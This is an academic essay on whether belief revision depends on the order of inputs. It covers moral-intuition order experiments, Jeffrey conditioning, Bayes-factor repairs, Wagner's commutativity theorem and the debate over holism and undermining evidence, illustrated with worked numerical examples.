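### Judgments along the way and judgments at the end

Most of these experiments don't directly test order-independence as the previous section defined it, because that would require comparing two people who have both received all the inputs. They instead compare someone who has judged only Switch with someone who has judged Push and then Switch.

In Mira's table of findings about fish, her credence that fish feel pain just after learning the painkiller finding is 0.6 if she learned it first, but 0.5 if she already knew about the brain finding. An experimenter who recorded only those two numbers would report an order effect, although Mira's final credence is the same in either order. The philosophers Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood call a difference measured before people have seen everything an *updating effect*, which may simply reflect learning. They reserve the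 name *genuine ordering effect* for differences that remain afterward.

A related problem is that participants often can't revise their answers. In the Göttingen experiment, the computer prevented them from changing earlier ratings. Suppose someone accepts Switch, then condemns Push and realizes they should have condemned Switch for the same reason. They now agree with a person who saw the cases in the opposite order and condemned both, but their recorded ratings of Switch still differ.

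Schwitzgebel has replied that professional philosophers are unlikely to learn anything from a brief description of a case they already know. The reply has some force, because a philosopher who has already considered Push should not think differently about Switch after being reminded of Push. But a reminder can still bring a consideration to mind, and people with limited time to reason may respond sensibly to it.

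The questions about general principles are a better test, because everyone answered them after judging all the cases. The evidence that order affects people's considered principles is mixed. In 2012, the order of the cases had a large effect on whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect. In 2015, 59% accepted it after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing Push or Drop first, so the effect did not reappear. Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that the two questionnaires differed. The newer one included the disaster cases, left out the luck cases and asked half the participants to reflect. Only 66 philosophers who did not already know about this research took it under conditions close to the original ones, which is too few to settle whether the 2012 result was a fluke.

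The order in which a whole profession first meets its examples might change its views for good, though nobody suggests that filling in one questionnaire does. Michael Otsuka has wondered whether this happened with the Loop case, a version of Switch in which the side track curves back toward the five, so that the trolley would still kill them if it did not hit the one person first. Philosophers generally think it permissible to divert the trolley in Loop, but they first met the case in a discussion that started from Switch. When Otsuka gave students a similar looping case after a bridge case, and before they had seen Switch, most of those who voted called the killing impermissible. In a preliminary look at published papers on the trolley problem, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no strong relation between the order of the cases and the authors' conclusions. This doesn't quite test Otsuka's idea,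 since authors may not present cases in the order in which they first thought about them.

### How many judgments change

Some philosophers, notably Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, argue that effects of order and wording make moral intuitions too unreliable to trust without independent support. McDonald et al. (2021), who studied wording, explain that an experiment can show that a way of forming moral judgments is unreliable if the judgments depend on something both sides agree is morally irrelevant, though it cannot show that a judgment is justified, because that is a moral question. The order in which someone happens to read two cases is usually morally irrelevant.

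Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, replies that it matters how many judgments would change. One of her examples is an experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron about a man who lies to sell a defective car. Participants judged the lie when the buyer was a stranger, an acquaintance and a friend, either in that order or in reverse. Lying to the friend was rated worse than lying to the stranger by 88% of participants when the stranger came first, compared with 66% when the friend came first. Demaree-Cotton infers that a randomly chosen participant had a 22% chance of giving a different answer in the other order. That rate is well below the error rate of about one half that Sinnott-Armstrong uses as a clear case of unreliability.

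The 22% is a minimum. It would be exact if order could push people in only one direction. But some participants might see a difference only in the order starting with the friend, and they would partly cancel out those who see it only in the other order. The two percentages are compatible with 34% of people changing one way and 12% the other, or 46% in all. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that comparing separate groups can't reveal the true extent of these effects, and they report a study that tested the same people under different framings.

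The minimum also varies widely between experiments. Demaree-Cotton's method puts it at 16% for philosophers' acceptance of double effect when only the order of Switch and Push is considered, 36% for Switch in the Göttingen experiment, and 42% for double effect when both pairs of cases favour the same answer. Wiegmann and colleagues describe the intuitions about four of their five cases as seriously flawed, but they think it would be hasty to say this of moral intuitions in general. Their participants had to answer after every case, and the cases came in an unusually smooth progression.

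Even a modest rate of order effects could matter for someone who reflects at length, because a view that depends on many judgments may be unstable even if most of them are stable. Suppose Mira's outlook rests on ten judgments, each with an independent 22% chance of depending on order. The chance that none of them does is 0.78 to the tenth power, or about 8%. In practice the judgments wouldn't be independent, and she might notice and correct some of the unstable ones.

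Andow, in *Reliable but not home free?*, adds that even if framing seldom changes which intuition people have, it can change how strong the intuition is, and counting changed verdicts leaves this out. Someone whose acceptance of Switch has dropped from firm to hesitant still gives the same yes-or-no answer, but is presumably easier to talk out of it later.

### The order of arguments

None of the experiments described so far varied the order of arguments. Each case requires a new judgment about a new action, whereas two arguments can bear on the same claim. Wiegmann and colleagues similarly distinguish the order of separate cases from the order of information within a single case, such as hearing the bad consequences of an action before the good ones. They note that studies of legal decisions and of children's moral judgments have found order effects within single cases, with participants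 sometimes giving more weight to early information and sometimes to late information.

The psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed a model in 1992, the belief-adjustment model, that predicts when each will happen. On this model a person keeps a current opinion, a number between 0 and 1, and adjusts it in response to each new item. How far it moves depends on how much room is left. When the items are arguments for or against a claim, a simple version of the rule is:

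after an argument for the claim: new opinion = old + *p* × (1 − old)

after an argument against it: new opinion = old − *n* × old

Here *p* and *n* are the strengths of the arguments, between 0 and 1. Suppose Mira starts at 0.5 on whether she must give away much of her income, and each argument has strength 0.5. If she hears the argument for giving first, she rises to 0.75 and then falls to 0.375. If she hears the argument against first, she falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625. The later argument has more influence because an opinion has further to fall when it is high and more room to rise when it is low. The gap between the two results is always *p* × *n*, so strong opposing arguments produce the largest order effects. Two arguments on the same side produce no order effect, since each removes a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to 0 or 1, and the order in which the fractions are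 multiplied doesn't change the result.

Hogarth and Einhorn expect later items to weigh more when people update after every item. But if people hear a short series of simple items and give an opinion only at the end, early items should weigh more. The first item sets the starting point, and people then make a single, insufficient adjustment for all the rest. With complicated items, people tend to update as they go even if nobody asks them to, so later items weigh more again. In a long series, early items gain weight because people respond less and less to each new one.

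The effect of order also depends on timing. In 1959 Norman Miller and Donald Campbell gave people the two sides of a lawsuit over damages. The later side had the advantage when a week separated the two sides and people gave their opinion immediately after the second. The earlier side did somewhat better when the sides came one after the other and people gave their opinion a week later.

The two Miras in the opening example each ended up closer to the argument they had heard first. Hogarth and Einhorn's model predicts this if the arguments were simple and each Mira waited until the end to form a view. If she had decided how much to give after each argument, she would more likely have favoured the last one. So anyone designing a procedure for reflection has to choose how often to ask people what they think, as well as what to show them first.

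## Jeffrey conditioning and the Bayes-factor repair

Strict conditioning is order-independent, but it applies only when a person becomes certain of something, and moral arguments rarely make anyone certain. In 1965 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule for experiences that change a person's credences without making the person certain of anything, such as a glimpse of a tablecloth in a dim room.

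Suppose the glimpse moves someone's credence in *E*, that the cloth is green, to a new value *x*. Jeffrey conditioning gives their new credence in any other proposition *H*:

new P(*H*) = *x* × old P(*H* given *E*) + (1 − *x*) × old P(*H* given not-*E*)

If *x* is 1, this is strict conditioning. With more than two alternatives, such as green, blue and violet, the sum has one term for each. The rule assumes rigidity, which means that the experience changes the probabilities of the alternatives but not the probability of anything else given one of them. Someone who was 90% sure that the cloth is linen if it is green should still be 90% sure of that after the glimpse. The formula doesn't determine what *x* should be.

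### Setting credences in two orders

Mira wonders whether crabs feel pain (*E*) and whether prawns do (*F*). She thinks the two animals are probably alike, so she gives 40 of her 100 points of confidence to "both feel pain", 10 to "only crabs", 10 to "only prawns" and 40 to "neither".

She watches a murky video of an injured crab and raises her credence that crabs feel pain from 0.5 to 0.8. By rigidity, the two possibilities in which crabs feel pain keep their ratio of 4 to 1, so they now have 64 and 16 points. The other two have 4 and 16. Her credence that prawns feel pain has risen to 0.68, although she hasn't seen a prawn. She then watches a video of an injured prawn and lowers her credence that prawns feel pain to 0.3. Since she treats prawns as a guide to crabs, her credence about crabs falls to about 0.63.

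If she sets her credence about prawns to 0.3 first, her credence about crabs drops to 0.38, and she then sets it to 0.8.

| Credence that | At the start | Crabs set to 0.8, then prawns to 0.3 | Prawns set to 0.3, then crabs to 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crabs feel pain | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Prawns feel pain | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.52 |

The statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell proved in 1982 that two updates of this kind give the same result in both orders only if neither changes the credences the other sets. Order would not have mattered if Mira had thought crabs had no bearing on prawns. But someone reflecting on their values can't count on this, because moral questions are often connected.

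### Whether the failure is a defect

Lange (2000), in *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?*, argues that this failure to commute need not be a defect, because swapping the assigned credences does not swap the experiences behind them. In an example with invented numbers, someone glances twice at a jellybean in poor light. The first glance raises their credence that the bean is red from 0.5 to 0.8, and the second lowers it to 0.3. The bean must have looked distinctly un-red the second time to have that effect on someone who was fairly sure it was red.

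Now suppose someone else goes from 0.5 to 0.3 and then to 0.8. Their first glance only had to count slightly against red, while their second must have counted strongly for it. Both people reach the same two numbers, but their glances are different, so they haven't had the same experiences in a different order. Similarly, the prawn video took Mira from 0.68 to 0.3 in one order but only from 0.5 to 0.3 in the other, so it probably wasn't the same video.

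Cassell (2019), in *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism*, objects that this doesn't work as a general defence of Jeffrey conditioning. If the inputs are the assigned credences, the rule is defective because they don't commute. If Lange is right that experiences are what should commute, the rule is still defective, because it takes the wrong kind of input. The objection has some force, since Jeffrey's formula starts from a credence the person has already reached, and so allows a move to 0.8 after any glance whatever. Lange can explain why Mira's two results needn't conflict, but the formula alone doesn't determine how she should respond to the same video in a different order.

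### Describing an input by its Bayes factor

A description of what the experience itself contributed seems to be missing. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap pointed out this difficulty in letters to Jeffrey in the late 1950s. The credence a person reaches after an experience reflects all their evidence, old and new, so it can't represent the new evidence alone. The mathematician Wagner, in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*, calls it "profoundly mistaken" to assume that people who learn the same thing must end up with the same credence in it.

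Hartry Field proposed an alternative in 1978, which amounts to describing each input by its Bayes factor, the new odds divided by the old odds. When the crab video took Mira from 0.5 to 0.8, the odds that crabs feel pain went from 1 to 4, so the factor was 4. A prawn video that takes her from 0.5 to 0.3 has a factor of 3/7. On Field's proposal, those factors are the inputs, and the credences of 0.8 and 0.3 are only what they produce from even odds. For an input with factor *β*, the new credence is

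new P(*E*) = *β* × old P(*E*) / (*β* × old P(*E*) + old P(not-*E*))

and Jeffrey's rule then adjusts everything else. The easiest way to do this is to multiply the weight of each possibility and rescale at the end. In the table below, the prawn video multiplies two possibilities by 3 and the other two by 7, which has the same effect on their ratios as a factor of 3/7.

| Who feels pain | Starting weight | Crab video | Prawn video | Final weight |
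| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 4 | × 4 | × 3 | 48 |
| Only crabs | 1 | × 4 | × 7 | 28 |
| Only prawns | 1 | × 1 | × 3 | 3 |
| Neither | 4 | × 1 | × 7 | 28 |

The final weights add up to 107. The cases in which crabs feel pain make up 76 of that total, so Mira's credence that crabs feel pain is about 0.71. Her credence that prawns do is about 0.48. Swapping the columns for the two videos doesn't change the result.

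Bayes factors also help with a puzzle raised by Brian Skyrms. Someone who glimpses a crow in the dark may end up with a fairly low credence that it is black. This looks like evidence against the theory that all crows are black, so it seems a person could undermine many theories just by looking at things in the dark. Lange suggests that if the crow looked much as any dusky object would in that light, the glimpse slightly raised the odds that it was black. The glimpse's bearing on the theory depends on that change in the odds, however low the final credence is.

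Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, show that the same arithmetic can combine the opinions of peers, with each peer's odds as the factor. When Mira, with a credence of 0.8, met peers with credences of 0.2 and 0.6, splitting the difference made her result depend on the order. If she multiplies odds instead, she gets 4 × 1/4 × 3/2 = 3/2, a credence of 0.6, in either order. She also doesn't have to count how many people she has consulted.

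Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that only this rule guarantees order-independence when Jeffrey conditioning follows each pooling step, provided the rule meets some further conditions. The pooled credence must depend only on the two people's credences, vary continuously with them, and not depend on who holds which. If both people are at 0.5, they must stay there, and if one is at 0.5, a higher credence in the other must give a higher result. However, the rule can produce a credence more extreme than either person's. Two peers who are both at 0.8 move to 0.94, which seems right only if they formed their opinions on separate evidence.

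### Wagner's theorem

Field showed that keeping the Bayes factors fixed is enough to make order irrelevant. Wagner (2002), in *Probability Kinematics and Commutativity*, proved that in most cases two Jeffrey updates lead to the same credences in both orders only if each has the same Bayes factors whether it comes first or second.

To put this in symbols, let *p* be the starting credences. On one route, a person updates on the alternatives *E*₁, *E*₂, … to reach *q*, and then on *F*₁, *F*₂, … to reach *r*. On the other route, they update on the *F*s to reach *q*′ and then on the *E*s to reach *r*′. The Bayes factor for *Eᵢ* against *Eₖ* in the step from *p* to *q* is

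B(*p* → *q*; *Eᵢ* : *Eₖ*) = [*q*(*Eᵢ*) / *q*(*Eₖ*)] / [*p*(*Eᵢ*) / *p*(*Eₖ*)]

If *r* = *r*′, then for every pair of *E*s and every pair of *F*s,

B(*p* → *q*; *Eᵢ* : *Eₖ*) = B(*q*′ → *r*′; *Eᵢ* : *Eₖ*)

B(*q* → *r*; *Fⱼ* : *Fₗ*) = B(*p* → *q*′; *Fⱼ* : *Fₗ*)

The theorem requires that for any two of the *E*s, some *F* has a positive probability of being true together with each of them, and that the same holds with the *E*s and *F*s exchanged. If there are only two *E*s and two *F*s, it is enough that all four combinations are possible, as they are for crabs and prawns.

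Mira's example shows why the theorem holds. Prawns feel pain in both "both feel pain" and "only prawns feel pain", so by rigidity the prawn video can't change the ratio of her credences in these two possibilities, no matter when she watches it. Only the crab video changes the ratio, multiplying it by the video's Bayes factor. If her final credences are the same in both orders, the final ratio is also the same, so the crab video must have had the same Bayes factor in both. When Mira set her credences to 0.8 and 0.3, the crab video had a factor of 4 if it came first but about 6.5 if it came second, so her final credences had to differ.

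In a 1988 paper, Jeffrey tried to simplify Field's method by dividing new probabilities by old ones instead of new odds by old odds, a mistake that Wagner corrects in the *Postscript*. Suppose Mira does this. In her first sequence, the prawn video raised her credence that prawns do *not* feel pain from 0.32 to 0.7, which multiplied it by about 2.19. If she watches that video first, when the credence is 0.5, the same multiplier takes it to 1.09, but a probability can't exceed 1. In Jeffrey's own example, the probabilities added up to 441/437, and arithmetic slips in the table made the problem harder to see. When Jeffrey learned of the error, he proposed rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1, but he never discussed the matter in print. Rescaling changes Jeffrey's quotients but not the Bayes factors, so the Bayes factors are what must stay the same.

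### Repeating the same glance

Field interpreted the number attached to an input as the direct effect of a sensory stimulus. Daniel Garber objected in 1980 that repeating the stimulus would then drive a person towards certainty. Suppose a glimpse of the tablecloth raises someone's credence that it is green from 0.2 to 0.4, which multiplies the odds by 8/3. They look again at once, and the cloth looks the same. If the second glance has the same factor, their credence rises to 0.64. After five glances it is 0.97, although the later glances showed them nothing new.

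Wagner replies that the Bayes factor should measure what a person learns, not the stimulus. People learn nothing new from repeated glances, so every glance after the first has a factor of 1. This avoids Garber's conclusion, but nobody can then tell the factor from the experience alone. In Frank Döring's example, two people see a shirt under a neon light, and it looks the same bluish green to both. One was almost sure the shirt was blue and becomes less confident, while the other was almost sure it wasn't and becomes more inclined to think it is. The factor for "blue" is below 1 for the first person and above 1 for the second, so Wagner has to say that they learned different things from the same look.

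A blog post, *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning*, points out that Garber's example doesn't meet the conditions of Wagner's theorem. Both glances are about whether the cloth is green, so combinations the theorem needs, such as "green according to one set of alternatives and not green according to the other", are impossible. Garber's objection therefore counts against giving each kind of experience a fixed factor, but not against the theorem.

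The post also concludes, more worryingly, that a person's present credences and new experience may not determine what they should believe next. How much the second glance should matter depends on what the person saw before, and a credence of 0.4 doesn't record that. The credence might come from an identical glimpse a moment ago or from something else. Memory helps only if the person can recall the earlier experience in enough detail to know that the new one adds nothing.

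Strict conditioning has no such trouble with repetition, because learning the same proposition a second time changes nothing. Gyenis (2014), in *Bayes rules all*, shows that Jeffrey conditioning on finitely many alternatives always amounts to strict conditioning on a proposition in a richer set of possibilities. For the crab video, that proposition could be that the video looks just the way it did. Suppose this is four times as probable if crabs feel pain as if they don't, say 0.8 against 0.2. Of Mira's original 100 points, the video then looks that way in 32 of the 40 for "both", 8 of the 10 for "only crabs", 2 of the 10 for "only prawns" and 8 of the 40 for "neither". Removing the rest leaves 50 points, and crabs feel pain in 40 of them, so her credence is 0.8, as before. In Gyenis's view, Jeffrey conditioning is a way to use evidence that is certain but unspecified. Mira, for example,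 is certain how the video looked, even if she can't put it into words.

This also explains the repeated glances. Someone who has just seen the cloth expects it to look the same a second later, whatever its colour. What they see on the second look is therefore about equally probable on either hypothesis, so its Bayes factor is close to 1.

Gyenis's result gives Lange some support as well. Alice and Bob both start with a credence of 2/3 that it will rain. They think RoboCop has an even chance of getting wet if it rains, and none if it doesn't. Alice looks at the sky and lowers her credence in rain to 1/2, then notices holes in RoboCop's umbrella and raises her credence that he will get wet to 1/2. Bob sets the same two credences in the opposite order, and ends with a credence of only 1/3 that RoboCop will get wet. Gyenis shows that if both apply strict conditioning throughout the richer set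 of possibilities, they can't have seen the same sky and the same holes. Seeing the holes first had raised Bob's credence in rain to 3/4, so he must have seen a clearer sky than Alice to bring it down to 1/2.

### A fixed multiplier for a moral argument

Applied to moral reflection, Field's repair represents an argument as a multiplier on the odds between moral views. Suppose Mira is evenly divided between an impartial view, on which only the size of a need matters, and a partial view, on which close ties are reasons in their own right. Singer's argument multiplies the odds of the impartial view by 3, and the argument from close ties halves them. Whichever argument she hears first, she ends up with odds of 3 to 2 for the impartial view, a credence of 0.6. For this to work in general, Singer's argument has to multiply the odds by 3 no matter when she hears it or what else she has heard.

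A factor of 3 can still move her credence by different amounts, from 0.5 to 0.75 but from 0.9 only to about 0.96. But the requirement is demanding. Mira, as the opening example describes her, doesn't meet it, because the argument from close ties moved her much less when she heard it second. People who follow Hogarth and Einhorn's model don't meet it either. In the example from the previous section, the argument for giving has a factor of 3 when it comes first and 5 when it comes second.

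Wagner's theorem does not apply to two arguments about the same pair of views, just as it does not apply to two glances at one cloth. Only the product of their Bayes factors has to be the same in both orders. But many arguments are about different, connected questions. Singer's is partly about whether distance matters, and the other is about whether parental love is a basic reason. Mira could accept either claim, both or neither, so if she responds to each argument by Jeffrey conditioning on its own question, the theorem requires each argument's Bayes factors to be the same in both orders.

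Garber's objection has a moral version too. Suppose Mira hears about the child in the pond, then a child in a burning house, then a child on a railway line. If each story multiplies the odds by 3, ten such stories will take her from even odds to 59,049 to 1. Jacobs (2025), in *Commutativity of probabilistic belief revision*, recommends treating evidence as a multiset, a collection whose items have no order but can occur more than once. Someone must still judge whether the burning-house story is a new argument or a repeat of the pond argument.

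It is also unclear what could justify a number like 3. Pettigrew and Weisberg suggest treating the factor for a sensory experience as the odds that someone with no prior opinion should adopt after having it. By analogy, the factor for Singer's argument would be the odds that an evenly divided person would hold after hearing it. But two evenly divided people can have very different beliefs about rescue, charity and distance, so the argument may affect them differently. This is part of a wider conflict between fixed factors and the role of background beliefs.

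Pettigrew and Weisberg also suggest reading the factor as a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the experience is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. This makes good sense for crabs, because pain would help to explain why a crab guards an injured claw. For Singer's argument, the ratio would be how much more probable it is that Mira finds the argument this convincing if the impartial view is correct than if it is not. A moral realist who thinks people's reactions are somewhat sensitive to moral truth can make sense of this ratio, but it is hard to estimate without an independent list of moral truths to check the reactions against. On an idealizing view, the impartial view is correct for Mira if she would accept it after ideal reflection. But whether she would accept it depends partly on how much weight the procedure gives to Singer's argument, and that weight is the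 factor to be estimated.

Someone might try to measure the factor instead, by simulating many copies of Mira and letting some hear Singer's argument first and others last. If the odds tripled in every case, that would be a good reason to use 3. But suppose they tripled for the copies who heard it first and rose by only half for those who heard it last. The designer could use 3, 1.5 or something in between, and any of these would make the final result independent of order. The designer couldn't tell from the measurements which number to use, and the choice could change which view Mira ends up thinking more likely.

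## Evidence that undermines other evidence

Field's repair makes order irrelevant by giving each input a fixed Bayes factor. But how much an input should count often depends on what else a person believes. A jellybean that looks red in ordinary light is probably red. But if someone knows that a tinted bulb makes every jellybean in the room look red, the jellybean's appearance is no evidence of its color. *Holism* is the view that what any input supports depends on background beliefs in this way.

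The discovery that the light is tinted is *undermining evidence*. It removes the support that the jellybean's red appearance gave to the conclusion that it is red, but it doesn't count against that conclusion, since a red jellybean is as likely as any other to be under a tinted light.

### Weisberg's dilemma

In *Commutativity or Holism?* (2009), Weisberg argued that neither strict nor Jeffrey conditioning can satisfy both holism and order-independence. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.1 that a jellybean is red. Looking at it in what they take to be ordinary light raises their credence to 0.9. The odds rise from 1/9 to 9, so the look has a Bayes factor of 81.

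Now suppose they learn about the tinted bulb before they look. This leaves their credence at 0.1, because the lighting has no bearing on the bean's colour. According to holism, their credence should stay at 0.1 when they then look, a Bayes factor of 1. But if they use Jeffrey conditioning on whether the bean is red, order-independence requires a factor of 81, by the same reasoning as in Wagner's theorem, so their credence would have to rise from 0.1 to 0.9 because of a look they already knew to be uninformative.

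It might seem that they could escape by giving up order-independence. They could then ignore the look whenever they already know about the bulb. But they would still be in trouble if they looked first. Suppose they begin with a credence of 0.1 that the light is tinted, and treat this as independent of the bean's colour. Here are their 100 points of credence before and after the look:

| | Before the look | After the look |
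| --- | --- | --- |
| Red bean, tinted light | 1 | 9 |
| Red bean, ordinary light | 9 | 81 |
| Other bean, tinted light | 9 | 1 |
| Other bean, ordinary light | 81 | 9 |

If they now learn that the light is tinted, they strike out the two rows with ordinary light. That leaves 9 points for a red bean and 1 for any other, so their credence that the bean is red is still 0.9, when the discovery should have returned it to 0.1.

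This doesn't depend on the numbers. Let *E* be the claim that the bean is red, *T* the claim that the light is tinted, and *x* the credence in *E* after the look. Since *E* and *T* are independent at the start, *T* has the same probability *t* whether or not *E* is true:

old P(*T* given *E*) = old P(*T* given not-*E*) = *t*

By rigidity, the look leaves both of these at *t*. The new credence in *T* is therefore *xt* + (1 − *x*)*t*, which is just *t*. It follows that

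new P(*E* given *T*) = new P(*T* given *E*) × new P(*E*) / new P(*T*) = *tx* / *t* = *x*

So learning *T* doesn't change the credence in *E*. If two claims are independent, they stay independent after a rigid update on either one.

Yet experiences seem to make previously irrelevant facts relevant all the time. Konek gives an example in *The Art of Learning*. You have been reading for an hour while leaning on your left elbow, which is irrelevant to whether you are about to have a heart attack. Then your left arm tingles and you start to panic. If a stranger now points out that you have been leaning on your elbow, you calm down, because a pinched nerve would explain the tingling. Konek thinks nearly every experience is like this, since there is nearly always some fact about the conditions that would show the experience to be a poor guide. Jeffrey intended his rule only for cases where rigidity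 holds, so if Konek is right, it almost never applies.

### Debunking a moral intuition

Cases like the tinted bulb also arise in moral reflection. Suppose Mira considers a child drowning in front of her and a child dying abroad, whom she could save just as easily. She has a strong intuition that ignoring the nearby child would be worse, which supports the principle that distance matters in itself. She then reads that people have such intuitions because their ancestors could help only those close by, and would have them whether or not distance mattered.

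Philosophers call this a debunking argument. If it is correct, it removes one of Mira's reasons for thinking that distance matters, but it doesn't show that distance is morally irrelevant.

Before Mira had the intuition, a theory about where such intuitions come from would have given her no evidence about whether distance matters. After she has had it, the theory should make her less confident. But the proof shows that the theory can't have this effect if she responded to the intuition by Jeffrey conditioning on the principle alone. If she had read the theory first, she would presumably have given the intuition little weight. Her view about distance would then depend on whether she read about evolution before or after she thought about the two children.

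### Choosing finer alternatives

Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, replies that Weisberg applied Jeffrey's rule to the wrong alternatives. Rigidity fails for "red" and "not red", so the rule does not apply to them. Wagner argues that, with suitable alternatives, the rule allows later discoveries to undermine earlier evidence in just the way Weisberg wants.

Miller (2016), in *Updating, undermining, and perceptual learning*, develops a similar reply, in which the alternatives include the possible underminer. For the jellybean, these would be the four rows of the table. The look could then change the points from 1, 9, 9 and 81 to 1, 89, 9 and 1. The credence that the bean is red still rises to 0.9, and the credence that the light is tinted stays at 0.1. But if the person learns that the light is tinted, the remaining rows have 1 point for a red bean and 9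 for a bean of any other color, so their credence that the bean is red returns to 0.1.

Order-independence also holds. The look multiplies the ordinary-light rows by about 9.9 and 0.012 and leaves the tinted-light rows unchanged. These multipliers can be the same whether the person looks before or after learning about the bulb. If the person already knows about the bulb, only the two tinted-light rows remain, so the look changes nothing. Field's repair therefore still works, provided the multipliers apply to combinations of colour and lighting rather than to colour alone.

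The difficulty is that the numbers 1, 89, 9 and 1 are inputs to Jeffrey's rule, so the person has to work out how the lighting affects the value of the look as evidence before applying the rule. Miller accepts this limitation and thinks that every Bayesian theory leaves something to be settled outside its rules. Miller reads Weisberg's objection as assuming that Jeffrey conditioning must be rejected unless it covers every case of learning from experience. In conversation with Miller, Weisberg has drawn the milder lesson that Bayesians should move to a more objective theory in which people update directly on their perceptual states.

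A more modest response is to stop trying to derive every credence from one set of alternatives. *Jeffrey conditioning, rigidity, and the defeasible red jelly bean* recommends "targeted updating", which applies Jeffrey's rule to particular claims where rigidity is plausible. This avoids Weisberg's example. But the paper concedes that his worries about order, and about where the inputs come from, become more pressing once we recognize how much background information matters.

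### Evidence with conditions attached

Gallow proposes a new rule in *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence; or Commutativity and Holism*. In his example, Sabeen sees a cube that looks red. She is 90% confident that the lighting is normal and 10% confident that it is a trick light, which can make things look any colour. Before looking, she thought the cube was equally likely to be red or green.

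Gallow thinks the look gives Sabeen evidence with conditions attached. If the lighting is normal, her evidence is that the cube is red. If it is a trick light, she has no evidence about the colour. She should update separately on each assumption and then combine the results:

new P(*H*) = P(*H* given *T*₁ and *E*₁) × P(*T*₁) + P(*H* given *T*₂ and *E*₂) × P(*T*₂) + …

Each *T* is a background theory, and each *E* is the evidence she has if that theory is true. For Sabeen this gives 1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.95. If she then learns that there is a trick light, only the second theory remains possible, so her credence that the cube is red returns to 0.5.

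This differs from learning the ordinary proposition "if the lighting is normal, the cube is red", an approach Gallow finds implicit in Wagner's reply. Strict conditioning on that proposition would remove only the possibility of a green cube in normal light, which held 45 of Sabeen's 100 points. The trick light has 10 of the remaining 55, so her credence in it would rise from 0.10 to 0.18. A green-looking cube would have raised it by the same amount. Sabeen could therefore tell in advance that, whatever she saw, she would become less confident that the lighting was normal. A bookmaker could sell her, for $99, a bet that pays $110 if the lighting is normal, then buy it back for $90 after she looked, making a certain $9 profit.

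The rule in this form never lets an experience change anyone's credence in the background theories, but some experiences should. If trick lights make cubes look red two times out of three, a red-looking cube should make Sabeen a little more suspicious of the lighting. Gallow therefore adds a multiplier for each theory, which depends on how well the theory predicted the evidence that the theories have in common. Here, that evidence is that the cube looks red. The trick-light theory predicted this slightly better, so Sabeen's credence in that theory rises from 0.10 to about 0.13.

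Gallow's rule is not order-independent if people apply it to their current credences each time they get new evidence. Each update holds fixed the credences in the theories that the new evidence depends on, and a later update can disturb those credences. Gallow's solution is to keep the starting credences and a complete record of the evidence, and to apply the rule once to the whole record. Suppose a cube looks red to Sabeen and later looks green. Her record implies that in normal light the cube would be both colours, so she can rule out normal light whichever colour she saw first.

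This works, but it gives up the convenience that Cripps valued in divisible rules, since people have to remember more than their current credences.

The rule's novelty is also debatable. Miller (2019), in *Holistic Conditionalization and Underminable Perceptual Learning*, shows that it is a special case of Jeffrey conditioning. In Sabeen's case, someone could apply Jeffrey's rule to the alternatives "normal light and red", "normal light and green" and "trick light", assign them credences of 0.9, 0 and 0.1, and reach the same 0.95. Gallow's rule is also rigid with respect to the combinations it uses. It adds a way to find the new credences, which Jeffrey's rule leaves open. Miller grants that this gives Gallow's rule some claim to explain more than Jeffrey's.

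### A model that meets both demands

Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, thinks there was never a problem to solve. In Huber's version, Sophia looks at a sock, and her credence that it is red rises from 0.1 to 0.9. If nothing else changed, as the simple use of Jeffrey's rule assumes, then she has no idea why she became more confident. For all she believes, the cause could have been eyesight, testimony, clairvoyance or a lapse of rationality, so she would have no reason to care about the lighting.

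We expect her to care because we know that she looked at the sock. If she knows it too, the model should include that knowledge, for example by having her condition on the proposition that the sock *appears* red. This would normally raise both her credence that the sock is red and her credence that the light makes all socks look red.

Mira, for example, starts with a credence of 0.5 in the principle that distance matters and a credence of 0.2 that the source of her intuitions about distance is unreliable. She treats the two as independent. With a reliable source, her chance of having the intuition that distance matters is 0.9 if the principle is true and 0.1 if it is false. With an unreliable source, the chance is 0.9 either way. The table divides 1,000 points among the possibilities (the numbers are invented).

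| | Starting points | Points left after she has the intuition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Principle true, source reliable | 400 | 360 |
| Principle false, source reliable | 400 | 40 |
| Principle true, source unreliable | 100 | 90 |
| Principle false, source unreliable | 100 | 90 |
| Total | 1,000 | 580 |

After Mira has the intuition, her credence in the principle is 450/580, or about 0.78. If she then learns that the source is unreliable, only the 90 points in each of the last two rows remain, and her credence returns to 0.5. If she learns of the unreliability first, she has 100 points on each side and a credence of 0.5. The intuition then reduces each side to 90 points, so her credence stays at 0.5. The debunking argument undermines the intuition, and her final credence is the same in either order.

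The proof about rigidity doesn't apply because having the intuition changes how Mira's belief about the source depends on her belief about the principle. The probability that the source is unreliable stays at 0.2 if the principle is true, but rises to 90/130, or about 0.69, if the principle is false. That is because if distance doesn't matter, Mira's intuition is a mistake, and an unreliable source is the most likely explanation.

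For the same reason, the intuition has no fixed Bayes factor for the principle. The factor is about 3.5 if Mira knows nothing more about the source, and 1 if she knows that it is unreliable. But the intuition always multiplies the four rows in the same ratio, 9 : 1 : 9 : 9.

The model also covers inconclusive debunking arguments, as most presumably are. Suppose the evolutionary theory quadruples the odds that the source is unreliable. Mira then ends up with a credence of about 0.64 in the principle, whether she learns of the theory before or after she has the intuition.

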